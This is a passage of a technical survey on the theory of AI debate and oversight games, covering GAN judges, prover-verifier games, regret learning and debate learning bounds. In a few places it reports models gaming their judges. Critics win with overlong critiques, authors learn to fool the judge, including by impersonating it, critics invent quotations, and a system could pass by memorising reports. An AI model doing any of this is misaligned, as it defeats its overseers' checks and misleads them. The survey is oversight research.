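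Gidel and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a pair in a small game called Colonel Blotto. Two colonels with equal armies each divide their troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Sending everyone to one battlefield loses to an opponent who concentrates on two, and so does spreading the troops evenly. Networks with four hidden layers of 16 units learned to avoid both mistakes. On average over 40 runs, the amount a best reply could gain against them fell during training. This is encouraging, but a division of troops among three battlefields is much simpler than an argument.

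### Satisfying a judge without learning the target

Even if the players reach an equilibrium, a limited judge may accept a player that has not learned what it was supposed to. The clearest results concern generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess.

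Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with *p* parameters can't reliably distinguish the full range of real images from a random sample of about *p*/ε² of them, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the sample has about 100 million images. A generator that produced only these memorised images would therefore pass. Much as in Lipton and Young's proof, the reason is that the number of different discriminators of a given size is limited, so a large enough sample can pass all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit is its size.

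They also prove that, if single generators can produce any chosen image, a mixture of about *p*/ε² generators can keep the discriminator from doing much better than chance, for any target distribution. One network with about *p*² parameters can play this mixture, again ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε. So an approximate equilibrium exists in which the generator wins, whether or not it has learned the true distribution.

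Suppose a company trains an AI system to write reactor safety reports that a judge network can't tell from those of experts. By the same argument, the system could pass by reproducing a large stock of memorised reports. A judge that chooses the subject is harder to fool this way, because a memorised report on one reactor won't answer a question about another. Oversight games usually let the judge choose, but this helps less if training draws its questions from a limited set whose answers the player can memorise.

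Expressing a good mixture is also easier than finding one by training. Arora and colleagues trained five generators and five discriminators together on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On a standard score for the quality and variety of images, the mixture reached 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single pair. A single pair with about five times as many parameters, roughly matching the mixture, scored 7.34. Training used the extra parameters less effectively in the larger pair than in the explicit mixture.

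### Transformers and long chains of thought

Current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the precision of such a network's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a single pass cannot solve problems outside TC⁰, a class that includes multiplying and sorting numbers. Most theorists believe this class excludes some problems in P, such as finding the output of an arbitrary circuit, whose gates may have to be evaluated one after another.

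Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can remove this limit because the transformer can read each result before computing the next. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, but that with polynomially many steps and a small change to the architecture, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

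Their later work measures what extra depth can do instead. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This is probably impossible at fixed depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) studies transformers that get blank tokens as extra working space and run their layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions can grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length, these transformers solve exactly the problems in NC, which parallel computers can solve very quickly. Problems whose steps must be done in order still seem to need a chain of thought.

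Splitting a claim makes the judge's work easier, but not necessarily Alice's. In a halving debate about a million-step computation with no shortcut, she must compute about 500,000 steps before her first statement. A transformer that answers in one pass will generally fail, however simple the final question put to the judge is. The same limit applies to the sub-claims in prover-estimator debate, so whether an argument is provable depends on how long Alice may think as well as on her network.

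Polynomially many steps are also too few for the hardest problems in PSPACE, unless P = PSPACE. For each problem in P, the theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but a particular model may not have them. The theorems also describe how the required resources grow with the input, so they don't determine which questions a given model can answer.

### Proof systems that networks learn

The first experiments tested whether small networks could learn a proof system. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to answer yes-or-no questions correctly and a prover to make it output "yes" regardless of the correct answer. They compared eight orders in which the two players could choose their strategies and the question could be revealed.

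If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose the right answer without learning anything about checking. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would also use real information against false claims. The equilibria match complete and sound proof systems only if the verifier commits first and sees the question afterwards. If both commit at the same time, before seeing the question, a good equilibrium exists, but so does one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

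In one experiment, each 10 × 10 image contained a small red or blue plus sign, and the verifier had to name its colour. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. Its "yes" answers were still right 99% of the time, compared with 0% for a verifier trained with a cooperative prover. The game taught the verifier to check the prover's messages, although checking a location is very easy in this task.

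*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the match between this game's equilibria and proof systems depends on assuming a verifier that never accepts a false claim, which limits the game to problems in NP. If the verifier may err, an equilibrium can be a bad proof system. The training loss is an average over questions, so when one true claim is common, the verifier may accept most false claims to avoid rejecting the common true one.

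Their main protocol, nip, instead penalises the verifier for its error rates on the true claim and the false claim it most often gets wrong, and lets the two players exchange many messages. They prove that its approximate Stackelberg equilibria, in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, are exactly the valid proof systems. A second protocol, mnip, adds another prover with the same goal and keeps the two provers from communicating, so that the verifier can cross-examine them. The table shows which problems each design could decide if the provers had unlimited computation.

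| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Debate | Two, competing | Many messages | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Many messages | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two, cooperating | Many messages | NEXP |

The equilibrium theorem assumes that the players' strategies include a valid proof system, so it does not show whether networks of a given size can represent one. Hammond and Adam-Day tested verifiers of different sizes on 10,000 pairs of small graphs. The verifier had to decide whether the two graphs in a pair were the same apart from the labels on their points, and it could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. With nip, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large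 enough to learn how to question the prover, while the smallest verifiers failed even with help.

The second experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Each of 4,877 programming problems came with a correct solution and a copy containing a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, nip and mnip improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. They also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, and mnip reduced it the most.

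Part of that advantage probably came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier learned to reject too many programs because the researchers trained it only on its own correct guesses. When they replaced some guesses with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while that of the interactive protocols changed little. Persistent errors fell under every protocol, especially debate. The training also left out two things the theory calls for, the search for worst cases and the special updates for a player that commits first. The results are therefore better evidence that questioning a stronger model can help than that the networks reached the theorem's equilibrium.

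## Learning to play games with vast numbers of possible arguments

Even if a network can represent a good strategy, the players still have to find it. Game theorists have known since the 1950s that players can approach an equilibrium by playing repeatedly and learning from the results. The standard methods keep a score for every possible move, which is impossible when the moves are texts. Researchers have therefore studied players that use a tool, such as a language model, to find good replies without checking every one.

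### From low regret to equilibrium

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analyse a method called multiplicative weights. The player starts with equal weights on all moves and picks each move with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player reduces the weight of every move that would have done badly. For example, a move that would have lost might keep 90% of its weight, while a move that would have won keeps all of it. After 50 rounds, a move that would always have lost has about 0.5% of the weight of one that would always have won.

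With *N* moves, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and 1, a suitable rate of reduction keeps the average regret per round below

√(2 ln *N* / *T*) + ln *N* / *T*,

whatever the opponent does. If both players of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. Let *v* be Alice's average payoff, and let each player's average regret be at most ε.

1. No fixed move would have earned Alice more than *v* + ε on average against Bob's past play.
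2. No fixed move by Bob would have held Alice below *v* − ε on average against her past play.
3. Let each player now pick a past round at random and play its strategy from that round. Alice then earns at least *v* − ε whatever Bob does, and Bob holds her to at most *v* + ε whatever she does.
4. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by changing alone.

The proof covers the average of all past strategies, but companies usually deploy the last version of a model. In matching pennies, for example, the players' latest strategies can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. To play the average, a company would have to keep many old versions, or at least a small set of them.

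Kenton, Janzer and colleagues looked for such cycles in practice in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model to play both an author of mathematical solutions and a critic, with a weaker AI as the judge. When they matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, they saw no clear cycling. This is encouraging, although comparing only neighbouring versions could miss a slow cycle.

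### External, internal and swap regret

This proof uses external regret, which compares a player with the best single move. Other kinds of regret allow more flexible comparisons. Suppose Alice has taken part in 100 debates and used three types of argument. The table shows how many debates each type would have won.

| What Alice used | Debates | Wins with statistics | Wins with an expert's opinion | Wins with an example |
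|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| An expert's opinion | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| An example | 20 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

Alice won 50 debates. She would have won 45 by using statistics every time and 50 by using either of the other types every time, so her external regret is zero.

Internal regret is the most she could have gained by replacing one type of argument with another whenever she used it. Citing an expert instead of statistics would have won 10 more debates, and no other single replacement does better, so her internal regret is 10. Swap regret allows for replacing all three types at once. If she had cited an expert instead of statistics, given an example instead of citing an expert, and used statistics instead of an example, she would have won 25 more debates.

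If all players have low external regret, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, if a mediator drew a move for each player from a known joint distribution, no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing the same move. Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by deviating even after hearing its own move. Low internal regret does too, but the number of rounds needed can then grow with *N*.

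In zero-sum games, each player's marginal strategy in either equilibrium is optimal, so low external regret is enough for debate. The stronger kinds of regret matter if training adds rewards that make the game non-zero-sum. For example, Kenton and colleagues penalised overlong critiques without giving the author an equal reward.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* that low internal regret alone means little when there are a huge number of moves. If Alice types random characters, she almost never produces any particular text, so replacing it with a better one would gain her almost nothing. Her internal regret is therefore close to zero.

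### Asking an oracle for the best reply

If each move is a text of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, there are *N* = 2^1000 possible moves, and ln *N* is about 693. By Freund and Schapire's formula, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes about 582,000 rounds, which is feasible. But the player would have to update about 10^301 weights after each round.

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study players with a best-reply oracle. Given a list of the opponent's past moves, it instantly returns the move that would have done best against them. They prove that even with this oracle, no method can guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in a total running time much shorter than √*N*. They also give a method that roughly matches this limit. For texts of 1,000 bits, the oracle therefore reduces the work from about 10^301 steps to about 10^150.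 (Chen and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on regret, but it concerns running time.)

A player who always chooses the best reply to past play can keep losing. In matching pennies, if Alice always shows the side that would have won most often so far, Bob can work out her choice and counter it, so she loses every round. She can avoid this by tossing a coin. But when she has 2^1000 texts to choose from, she first has to find out which ones are worth mixing, and each call to the oracle returns only one. In Hazan and Koren's hardest games, each best reply is only slightly better than the one before, so she must go through a very long series of them.

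### Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader

Chen and colleagues therefore assume a stronger oracle, which adds a random bonus to the score of every possible text before it picks the best one. They use an algorithm that Kalai and Vempala published in 2005, called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader:

1. Draw a separate random bonus for each text from an exponential distribution, so that large bonuses are rare.
2. Play the text with the largest bonus.
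3. After each round, add to each text's total the payoff it would have earned against the opponent's latest move.
4. Play the text for which the total plus the bonus is highest, then go back to step 3.

The oracle does the scoring, so the player makes only one call per round. The expected external regret over *T* rounds is O(√(*T* ln *N*)) and comes from two sources. First, a large bonus can lead the player to choose a text with a worse record, which adds at most about the size of the largest bonus to the regret. Second, the player chooses without counting the round it is about to play, which adds regret only if that round would change which text leads. Larger bonuses make such changes rarer. With an average bonus of √(*T* / ln *N*), each source contributes about √(*T* ln *N*).

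Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes 693/0.05², or about 277,000 rounds. The average bonus is then 20 points, and the largest of the 2^1000 bonuses is about 13,900. Doubling the length of the texts squares *N* but only doubles the number of rounds needed.

All of this depends on the oracle's bonuses. A player with an ordinary best-reply oracle can't add them itself, because it would have to draw 2^1000 random numbers. In the theorem, the stronger oracle's exponential work counts as one step. The player also needs new bonuses in each round if its opponent adapts to its choices, as a debater would.

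Chen and colleagues also give a method that keeps both internal and external regret low. It treats each possible replacement of one text by another as a move and looks for the best replacement. Run for 277,000 rounds with a 1% chance of failure, it would call the oracle nearly 5 million times per round and more than a trillion times in total. The number of calls is polynomial, but impractical if each call requires running a language model.

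Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge, are now mainly of historical interest. The debaters argued over 100 reading questions for up to five rounds each, and only they could see the passage. The researchers added noise to the judge's probabilities, to the debaters' choice of words, or to both. The judge chose the right answer significantly more often with both kinds of noise than with none (p = 0.045), but with three variants tested, at least one result this strong could arise by chance about one time in eight. The experiments did not test the theorem, which is about learning over many games with noise added to the score of every possible text.

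### A small game hidden in a large one

Most of the 2^1000 texts are gibberish, so the game that matters may be much smaller. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, assume that an unknown set of *r* good texts always earns more than the rest. Formally, the payoffs are

*A* = *A*₀ + ρ*A*₁,

where *A*₀ is 1 for good texts and 0 for all others, *A*₁ can be anything between 0 and 1, and ρ is a constant below 1 (unrelated to the stability of an argument). If ρ is 0.5, a good text earns between 1 and 1.5, and any other text earns at most 0.5.

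Their method finds the good texts by building up a list:

1. Start with one arbitrary text.
2. Play only texts on the list, using a learning method with low swap regret.
3. For each text on the list, ask the oracle which of the *N* texts would have been the best replacement for it.
4. Add any new texts and, if the list has grown, restart the learning method.

Every text the oracle returns is good, because a good text would have earned at least 1 in each round and any other text at most ρ. The list can therefore grow at most *r* times. While it isn't growing, the best replacement for each text is already on the list, so low swap regret on the list means low swap regret among all *N* texts. Each of the roughly *r* phases adds regret of at most about √(*Tr* log *r*), which gives a total of

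O(√(*Tr*³ log *r*)).

The running time doesn't depend on *N* if each call to the oracle counts as one step. Since a game may have no hidden set, Buzaglo and colleagues combine this method with Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader in an algorithm that learns how much to rely on each. This keeps external regret at O(√(*T* log *N*)) in every game.

The proof assumes that the list grows whenever a new best reply appears, but the algorithm as printed adds texts only during the first log *T* rounds, which is fewer than 20 out of 277,000. If Bob switches to a new line of argument after that, Alice may never add the best reply to it. Limiting the list's length instead of the time spent building it would probably fix this. The first text is arbitrary and may not be a good one, but this adds at most one useless text to the list.

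The definition is also too strict for debate. If both players had hidden sets, each would have to earn more when both argue well than when both write gibberish. That is impossible in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But the proof only requires a good text to do better than a bad one against the same reply, which can hold for both players.

A harder problem is that the number of rounds grows with *r*³. If we again ignore constants, reaching an average swap regret of 0.05 takes about 920,000 rounds with 10 good texts and 1.8 billion with 100. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of the hidden set as all grammatical sentences, but even a set of a million sentences would take more than 10^21 rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful only if no more than a few dozen arguments are worth considering.

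### Language models as oracles

A perfect best-reply oracle would be far more powerful than any language model. In the debate over whether RSA-2048 is prime, it would lead Bob to a factor in a single step. The theorems count each call to the oracle as one step, and this assumption removes the difficulty that makes obfuscated arguments possible.

The evidence on real models comes from much smaller games. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* that the regret of language models often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. They also proved that a model's behaviour resembles Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader under certain assumptions about the people whose decisions it learned from. The models they tested chose from a short list of options, so the results show little about searching through texts.

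*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that an untrained model relied on memorised solutions to well-known games. After training, models could usually solve a game with three moves per player even when it was hidden in one with 12, provided that the extra moves were clearly inferior. They failed when the extra moves were random. These results give some support to the idea of a hidden game, but 12 moves are far fewer than 2^1000.

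Implementing the oracle also requires knowing how the judge would have ruled on texts that nobody wrote. With a human judge, the players would need an accurate model of that person's judgement, and learning an unknown judge's standards is a separate problem.

### When every debate has a new question

The link between regret and equilibrium requires the same payoffs in every round, but each training debate usually has a new question. The regret bounds still hold when the payoffs change, but they compare the player with the best single text for all questions. No text is a good answer to every question, so a player could have low regret and still argue badly.

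One solution is to treat a whole network as a move, since one network can give different answers to different questions. For networks with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln *N* is about 11 billion, and the same formula gives about 4.4 trillion debates for an average regret of 0.05. This is a worst-case bound, so training may need far fewer. But the oracle would have to find the best network for all past debates, which is the problem that training was supposed to solve.

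### Low regret and the truth

Regret depends on the judge's verdicts, even when they are wrong. If the judge prefers long answers, players with low regret will learn to write long answers, and a hidden set will contain whichever texts win.

This happened in Kenton and colleagues' first experiments. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length, and they think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training. Debate worked better when they limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as the author learned to fool the judge, for example by impersonating it. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily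 swayed.

In another test, the critic received a reward for convincing the judge of the truth. It learned slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A player may therefore be able to identify the right answer but not argue for it successfully.

The judge's own ability matters too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that in coding and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters were told that winning was their primary objective. Human judges corrected their mistakes through debate, but weaker AI judges did not. Better learning methods would help debaters win before either kind of judge, but debaters have a reason to be right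 only if the judge responds to good arguments.

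## Learning when the judge's standards are unknown

Without the oracle that the regret algorithms rely on, debaters have to infer a judge's standards from past verdicts. Lechner and colleagues make this the central problem. They doubt that AI systems' advantage over people will come mainly from computing power, because even a superhuman system probably can't solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has more likely learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

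### One verdict per debate

In their model, Alice and Bob debate a series of yes-or-no questions. They have a list of possible judges but don't know which one is real. Each round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives, and Alice predicts the answer.
2. Alice and Bob take turns giving arguments, Alice for her answer and Bob against it.
3. The judge reads the arguments and gives a verdict of yes or no.

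The debaters see the verdict but never the right answer, which is the one Alice could get the judge to give no matter how Bob replied. Every question has exactly one such answer. Each possible judge determines the right answer to every question, but two judges with the same right answers may respond to different arguments. Alice makes a mistake whenever she predicts the wrong answer, even if she wins the debate.

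### Counting mistakes with a tree

In ordinary online learning, the learner finds out the right answer after each prediction. The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes it may have to make. It is defined using trees with a question at each fork and one branch for each answer, in which every path from top to bottom fits some rule the learner considers possible. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes such a tree as an adversary's strategy. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary declares the opposite answer right and moves down that branch. If every path has *L* forks, the learner makes *L* mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the largest *L* for which such a tree exists.

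An infinite set of rules can have a small dimension. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of rules that answer "yes" for exactly one number and "no" for all others. The learner can say "no" until it is wrong once, and then it knows the number, so the dimension is 1. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) describes Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, which never makes more mistakes than the dimension. For each possible answer, the algorithm computes the dimension of the rules that would remain if that answer were right, and it predicts the answer with the larger dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least 1.

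Debaters have less information to learn from than an ordinary learner. Suppose the question in every round is whether a company should reject a certain contract, and the debaters can choose from 40 arguments. Either the judge always says "no", in which case the right answer is "no", or it says "yes" whenever a debater raises one particular argument of the 40, in which case the right answer is "yes". An ordinary learner would make at most one mistake, because it would find out the right answer after the first round.

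The debaters can test only two arguments per round, so they may need 20 rounds to find out. During these rounds, each "yes" Alice predicts is wrong if the answer is "no", and each "no" is wrong if the deciding argument is in the last pair. She makes 20 predictions, so she makes at least 10 mistakes under one of these two judges. She can limit her mistakes to at most 10 by alternating between "yes" and "no".

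The debate learning dimension extends this reasoning to any list of judges. A debate tree has a question at each node and a branch for everything the debaters could do there, meaning every prediction combined with every sequence of arguments. Each branch also has a verdict, and some possible judge must fit all the verdicts along any path. For a path *q*, let *H*(*q*) contain the right answers according to each judge that fits it, and let *m*(*h*, *q*) be the number of predictions on the path that are wrong if *h* gives the right answers. The depth of the tree is

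the minimum over all paths *q* of the maximum over all *h* in *H*(*q*) of *m*(*h*, *q*),

and the dimension *d* is the greatest depth of any debate tree. The formula takes a minimum because the debaters choose the path. It takes a maximum because they never learn the answers, so the worst of the judges that fit all the verdicts may turn out to be the real one.

Lechner and colleagues prove that *d* is the best possible limit on mistakes for debaters who cooperate and don't randomise. The proof that they can't do better uses a tree of depth *d*. The questions and verdicts follow a path down the tree, and at the end at least *d* of the predictions are wrong for some judge who fits every verdict. Because the debaters' moves are predictable, that judge could have been the real one from the start.

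The debaters use a version of Littlestone's algorithm to keep their mistakes to at most *d*. For each possible move, they work out the largest total number of mistakes, past and future, that any remaining judge could cause, and they choose the move with the smallest total. This total is at most *d* at the start, and it can't rise later because it already allows for every verdict and question that might come next.

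### Losses and regret

In most debate proposals the players compete. Alice loses if the verdict differs from her prediction, and otherwise Bob loses. But Bob can't win if Alice predicts the right answer and chooses arguments he can't refute. Lechner and colleagues call such a round irrefutable and define Bob's regret as his losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. Alice could win every round if she knew the judge, so her regret is the number of rounds she loses.

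The total number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets. Suppose there are *T* rounds, of which *U* are irrefutable:

1. Alice's prediction is right in every irrefutable round, so she makes at most *T* − *U* mistakes.
2. Exactly one player loses each round, so *T* equals Alice's losses plus Bob's losses.
3. The number of mistakes is therefore at most Alice's losses plus Bob's losses minus *U*, which is the sum of their regrets.

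For example, if Alice loses 10 of 100 rounds and Bob loses the other 90, of which 75 are irrefutable, Alice makes at most 10 + 15 = 25 mistakes.

A one-question example shows why Lechner and colleagues prefer regret to losses as an objective. The same question comes up in all *T* rounds, and Alice has two arguments. If she uses the decisive one, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge gives whichever answer Bob names. Alice doesn't know the right answer or which argument is decisive, so she has four combinations of answer and argument to try.

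Her best strategy is to pick a combination at random, keep it while she wins, and switch to an untried one when she loses. The right combination is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so she loses at most 1.5 rounds on average.

Now suppose Bob wants to minimise his losses in the worst case. In the worst case Alice happens to play the right combination from the start, and Bob loses all *T* rounds whatever he does. By this standard all his strategies are equally good, including the strategy of always naming Alice's own answer. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, Bob agrees with her, she wins, and she never changes her mind. This happens a quarter of the time, so she makes at least *T*/4 mistakes on average. (She may also reach this combination after losing with another, which brings the average to about *T*/3.)

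If Bob minimises regret, he always names the opposite of Alice's answer. Alice then loses with every combination except the right one, so she soon finds it. Over 1,000 rounds, she makes at most 1.5 expected mistakes, compared with at least 250 under the other objective.

This is less of a warning about real training than it seems. Bob's losses and his regret differ only by rounds he couldn't have won, so he has the same reason to win each round he can, whether he is minimizing losses or regret. If Bob agrees with Alice when she is wrong, he loses rounds he could have won, and training that rewards winning would discourage this. The problem arises only if we judge Bob solely by how he does against his worst possible opponent.

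### Opponents and partners

Another example compares competing debaters with cooperating ones. It has one special question and an endless supply of routine ones. Both debaters know that the right answer to every routine question is "no", but Bob can defeat one of Alice's two arguments on each, and she can't tell which one in advance. On the special question, the judge gives the right answer whatever the debaters say, so a single round reveals that answer.

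Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, the first time they see the special question. If the debaters compete and every question is a new routine one, Alice picks the weaker argument half the time, so she can't guarantee an expected regret below *T*/2. Guessing at random whenever the special question comes up doesn't raise this worst-case regret, so it counts as an optimal strategy. But if Alice uses this strategy and the special question comes up in every round, she makes *T*/2 mistakes on average.

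Lechner and colleagues say in their introduction that learning can be impossible for opponents in cases where partners learn easily. Their example doesn't support such a strong claim. A competing Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question makes at most one mistake, yet has the same worst-case regret as one who guesses. The bad result comes from a criterion that treats remembering and guessing as equally good, not from competition.

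In principle, partners can always do at least as well as opponents, because they could agree to make the same moves. But they are hard to train, because their goal is to minimise Alice's mistakes and a trainer can't reward them for this when nobody sees the right answers. If the trainer instead rewarded both whenever the judge agreed with Alice, Bob would have a reason to support her wrong answers, just as in the one-question example. Competition at least gives one player a reason to look for errors.

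The partners' algorithm would also take far too much computation. If each debater gives one argument of 1,000 bits, there are 2^2001 possible moves on every question, and the algorithm has to consider every way each move could turn out. The theorem is about how many verdicts the debaters need if their computation is unlimited.

### When some verdicts are wrong

In ordinary online learning, wrong feedback does limited damage. If the learner receives *k* wrong answers, a good algorithm makes at most

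*k* + O(√(*kL*) + *L*)

mistakes, where *L* is the Littlestone dimension. Over time, its error rate approaches the rate of wrong feedback.

In debate the damage can be much greater. Suppose the judge in the contract example wrongly says "no" the first ten times it should say "yes". The debaters then have to try each argument 11 times before they can rule it out, which takes 220 rounds instead of 20. If Alice keeps alternating, she may make 110 mistakes instead of 10.

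Lechner and colleagues use this example to prove that, for every *d*, there are judges with whom *k* wrong verdicts cause on the order of *kd* mistakes. They put the average at nearly *kd*, but they overlook that "no" becomes more likely to be right after a long run of "no" verdicts. Correcting this gives about *kd*/2, which is still of order *kd*.

They also give a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any list of judges:

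1. Run 4*k* separate copies of the partners' algorithm.
2. Predict the answer that most copies favour.
3. Pick one copy at random, use its arguments, and show the verdict only to that copy.

At most *k* copies receive a wrong verdict. When the majority is wrong, at least 2*k* copies vote for the wrong answer, and at least *k* of these have received only correct verdicts. The randomly chosen copy is one of them with probability at least 1/4. Each such copy can be chosen and wrong at most *d* times, so this happens at most 4*kd* times in total, and the majority is wrong at most four times as often as that.

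Over 100,000 rounds with 1,000 wrong verdicts and a dimension of 10, an ordinary online learner would make about 1,110 mistakes, ignoring constants. In the contract example, debaters would make at least about 5,000 on average. The general guarantee allows 160,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of rounds, so it does not limit mistakes in this case.

The kind of error the judge makes matters as much as the number of errors. In another example, the same answer is right for every question, but on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters who choose arguments at random get the right verdict three quarters of the time. If Alice predicts that the right answer is the most common past verdict, she makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many debates there are.

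Suppose that in a random third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong answer whatever the debaters say. The judge is then right exactly half the time, and the debaters learn nothing from its verdicts. Over 300 rounds, it makes about 150 mistakes, about 100 of them in the unreliable rounds. If the judge instead reversed its usual verdict in those rounds, it would be right seven times in 12, and the debaters could still learn the answer.

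Independent errors would also do little harm in the contract example. If each verdict had a 10% chance of being wrong, the debaters could try each pair of arguments 15 times and follow the majority. After 300 rounds, they would know the answer with more than 99.9% probability. But they would never learn it if the judge overlooked the deciding argument every time.

This is probably the most useful lesson for real training, since people share blind spots and AI judges have consistent weaknesses, such as the preference for long critiques that Kenton and colleagues found. The exact numbers carry over less well, because the examples use judges designed to reveal as little as possible, whereas a network can often learn from similar questions, and because real debaters have no complete list of possible judges. The examples rule out a guarantee that holds for every list, but they don't show how often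 training would fail.

### Checking a learner with less data

The problem is easier if the judge can obtain some right answers itself. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a model. The client wants to know whether the model is almost as good as the best in some class, without collecting enough data to train one itself. Refereed delegation could confirm that the company ran the agreed training program, but the data might have been poor, or the program might have run correctly and still produced a bad model.

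In their model, called PAC verification, an honest company must be able to convince the client that a good model is good. A dishonest one must almost always fail to pass off a bad model, however much computation it has. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

If some model in the class makes no errors, the client can test the company's model on random examples. Detecting an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε² examples, or 400 for a rate of 5%, ignoring constants. Learning takes a number of examples that grows with the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that its models can label in every possible way. This dimension can be arbitrarily large, so checking can take fewer examples than learning by any factor.

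Usually no model is perfect, so a test of this kind is not enough. An error rate of 15% might be excellent or poor, depending on how well the best model in the class could do. The client therefore needs evidence that no model in the class does much better.

For simple classes of rules, the company can supply evidence that its rule is close to the best in the class. Suppose a bank approves every loan applicant whose credit score is above some cut-off. The company claims that 8% of applicants have a score below 500 and would repay, and another 8% have a score above 600 and would default. Any cut-off either rejects everyone in the first group or approves everyone in the second, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 8%. The client can check both shares with a modest sample. If they are correct and the company's rule has an error rate of 12%, the client knows that this is within four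 percentage points of the lowest error rate any cut-off can achieve.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with a separate cut-off for each of *d* groups. Learning such a rule takes about *d* examples, while checking that its error rate is at most about twice the best possible takes only about √*d*. With 10,000 groups, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The client needs fewer examples because it tests whether the company's whole list of shares fits a random sample, instead of estimating each share separately. Without the company's help, even estimating the best possible error rate would take close to *d* examples.

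The company can also give the client access to a kind of data that is harder to obtain. Some rules are hard to learn from random examples but easy for a learner who can choose which examples to have labelled. For a broad class of rules that includes small decision trees, the client can ask the company for the labels it wants and mix in some requests whose answers it already knows, so the company risks being caught if it lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) presents further protocols that reduce the amount of data the client needs or let it use a kind that is easier to obtain.

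Verification does not always take less data than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of models for which it takes as many examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. The class is artificial, like the debate examples, but it rules out a general method that always saves data.

### Models that prove their own answers

A model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong on the question a user cares about. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. The verifier is a program that people have written and analysed in advance, and it rejects any wrong answer with high probability, however that answer is defended. A model is β-self-proving if, on a random question, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. If the verifier accepts a wrong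 answer with probability at most *s*, the model is right with probability at least β − *s*.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own exchanges and learns from the accepted ones, so it can't improve until the verifier accepts some of them.

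They prove that transcript learning works under certain conditions. Let *A* be the probability that the model reproduces the example proofs exactly. The theorem assumes that:

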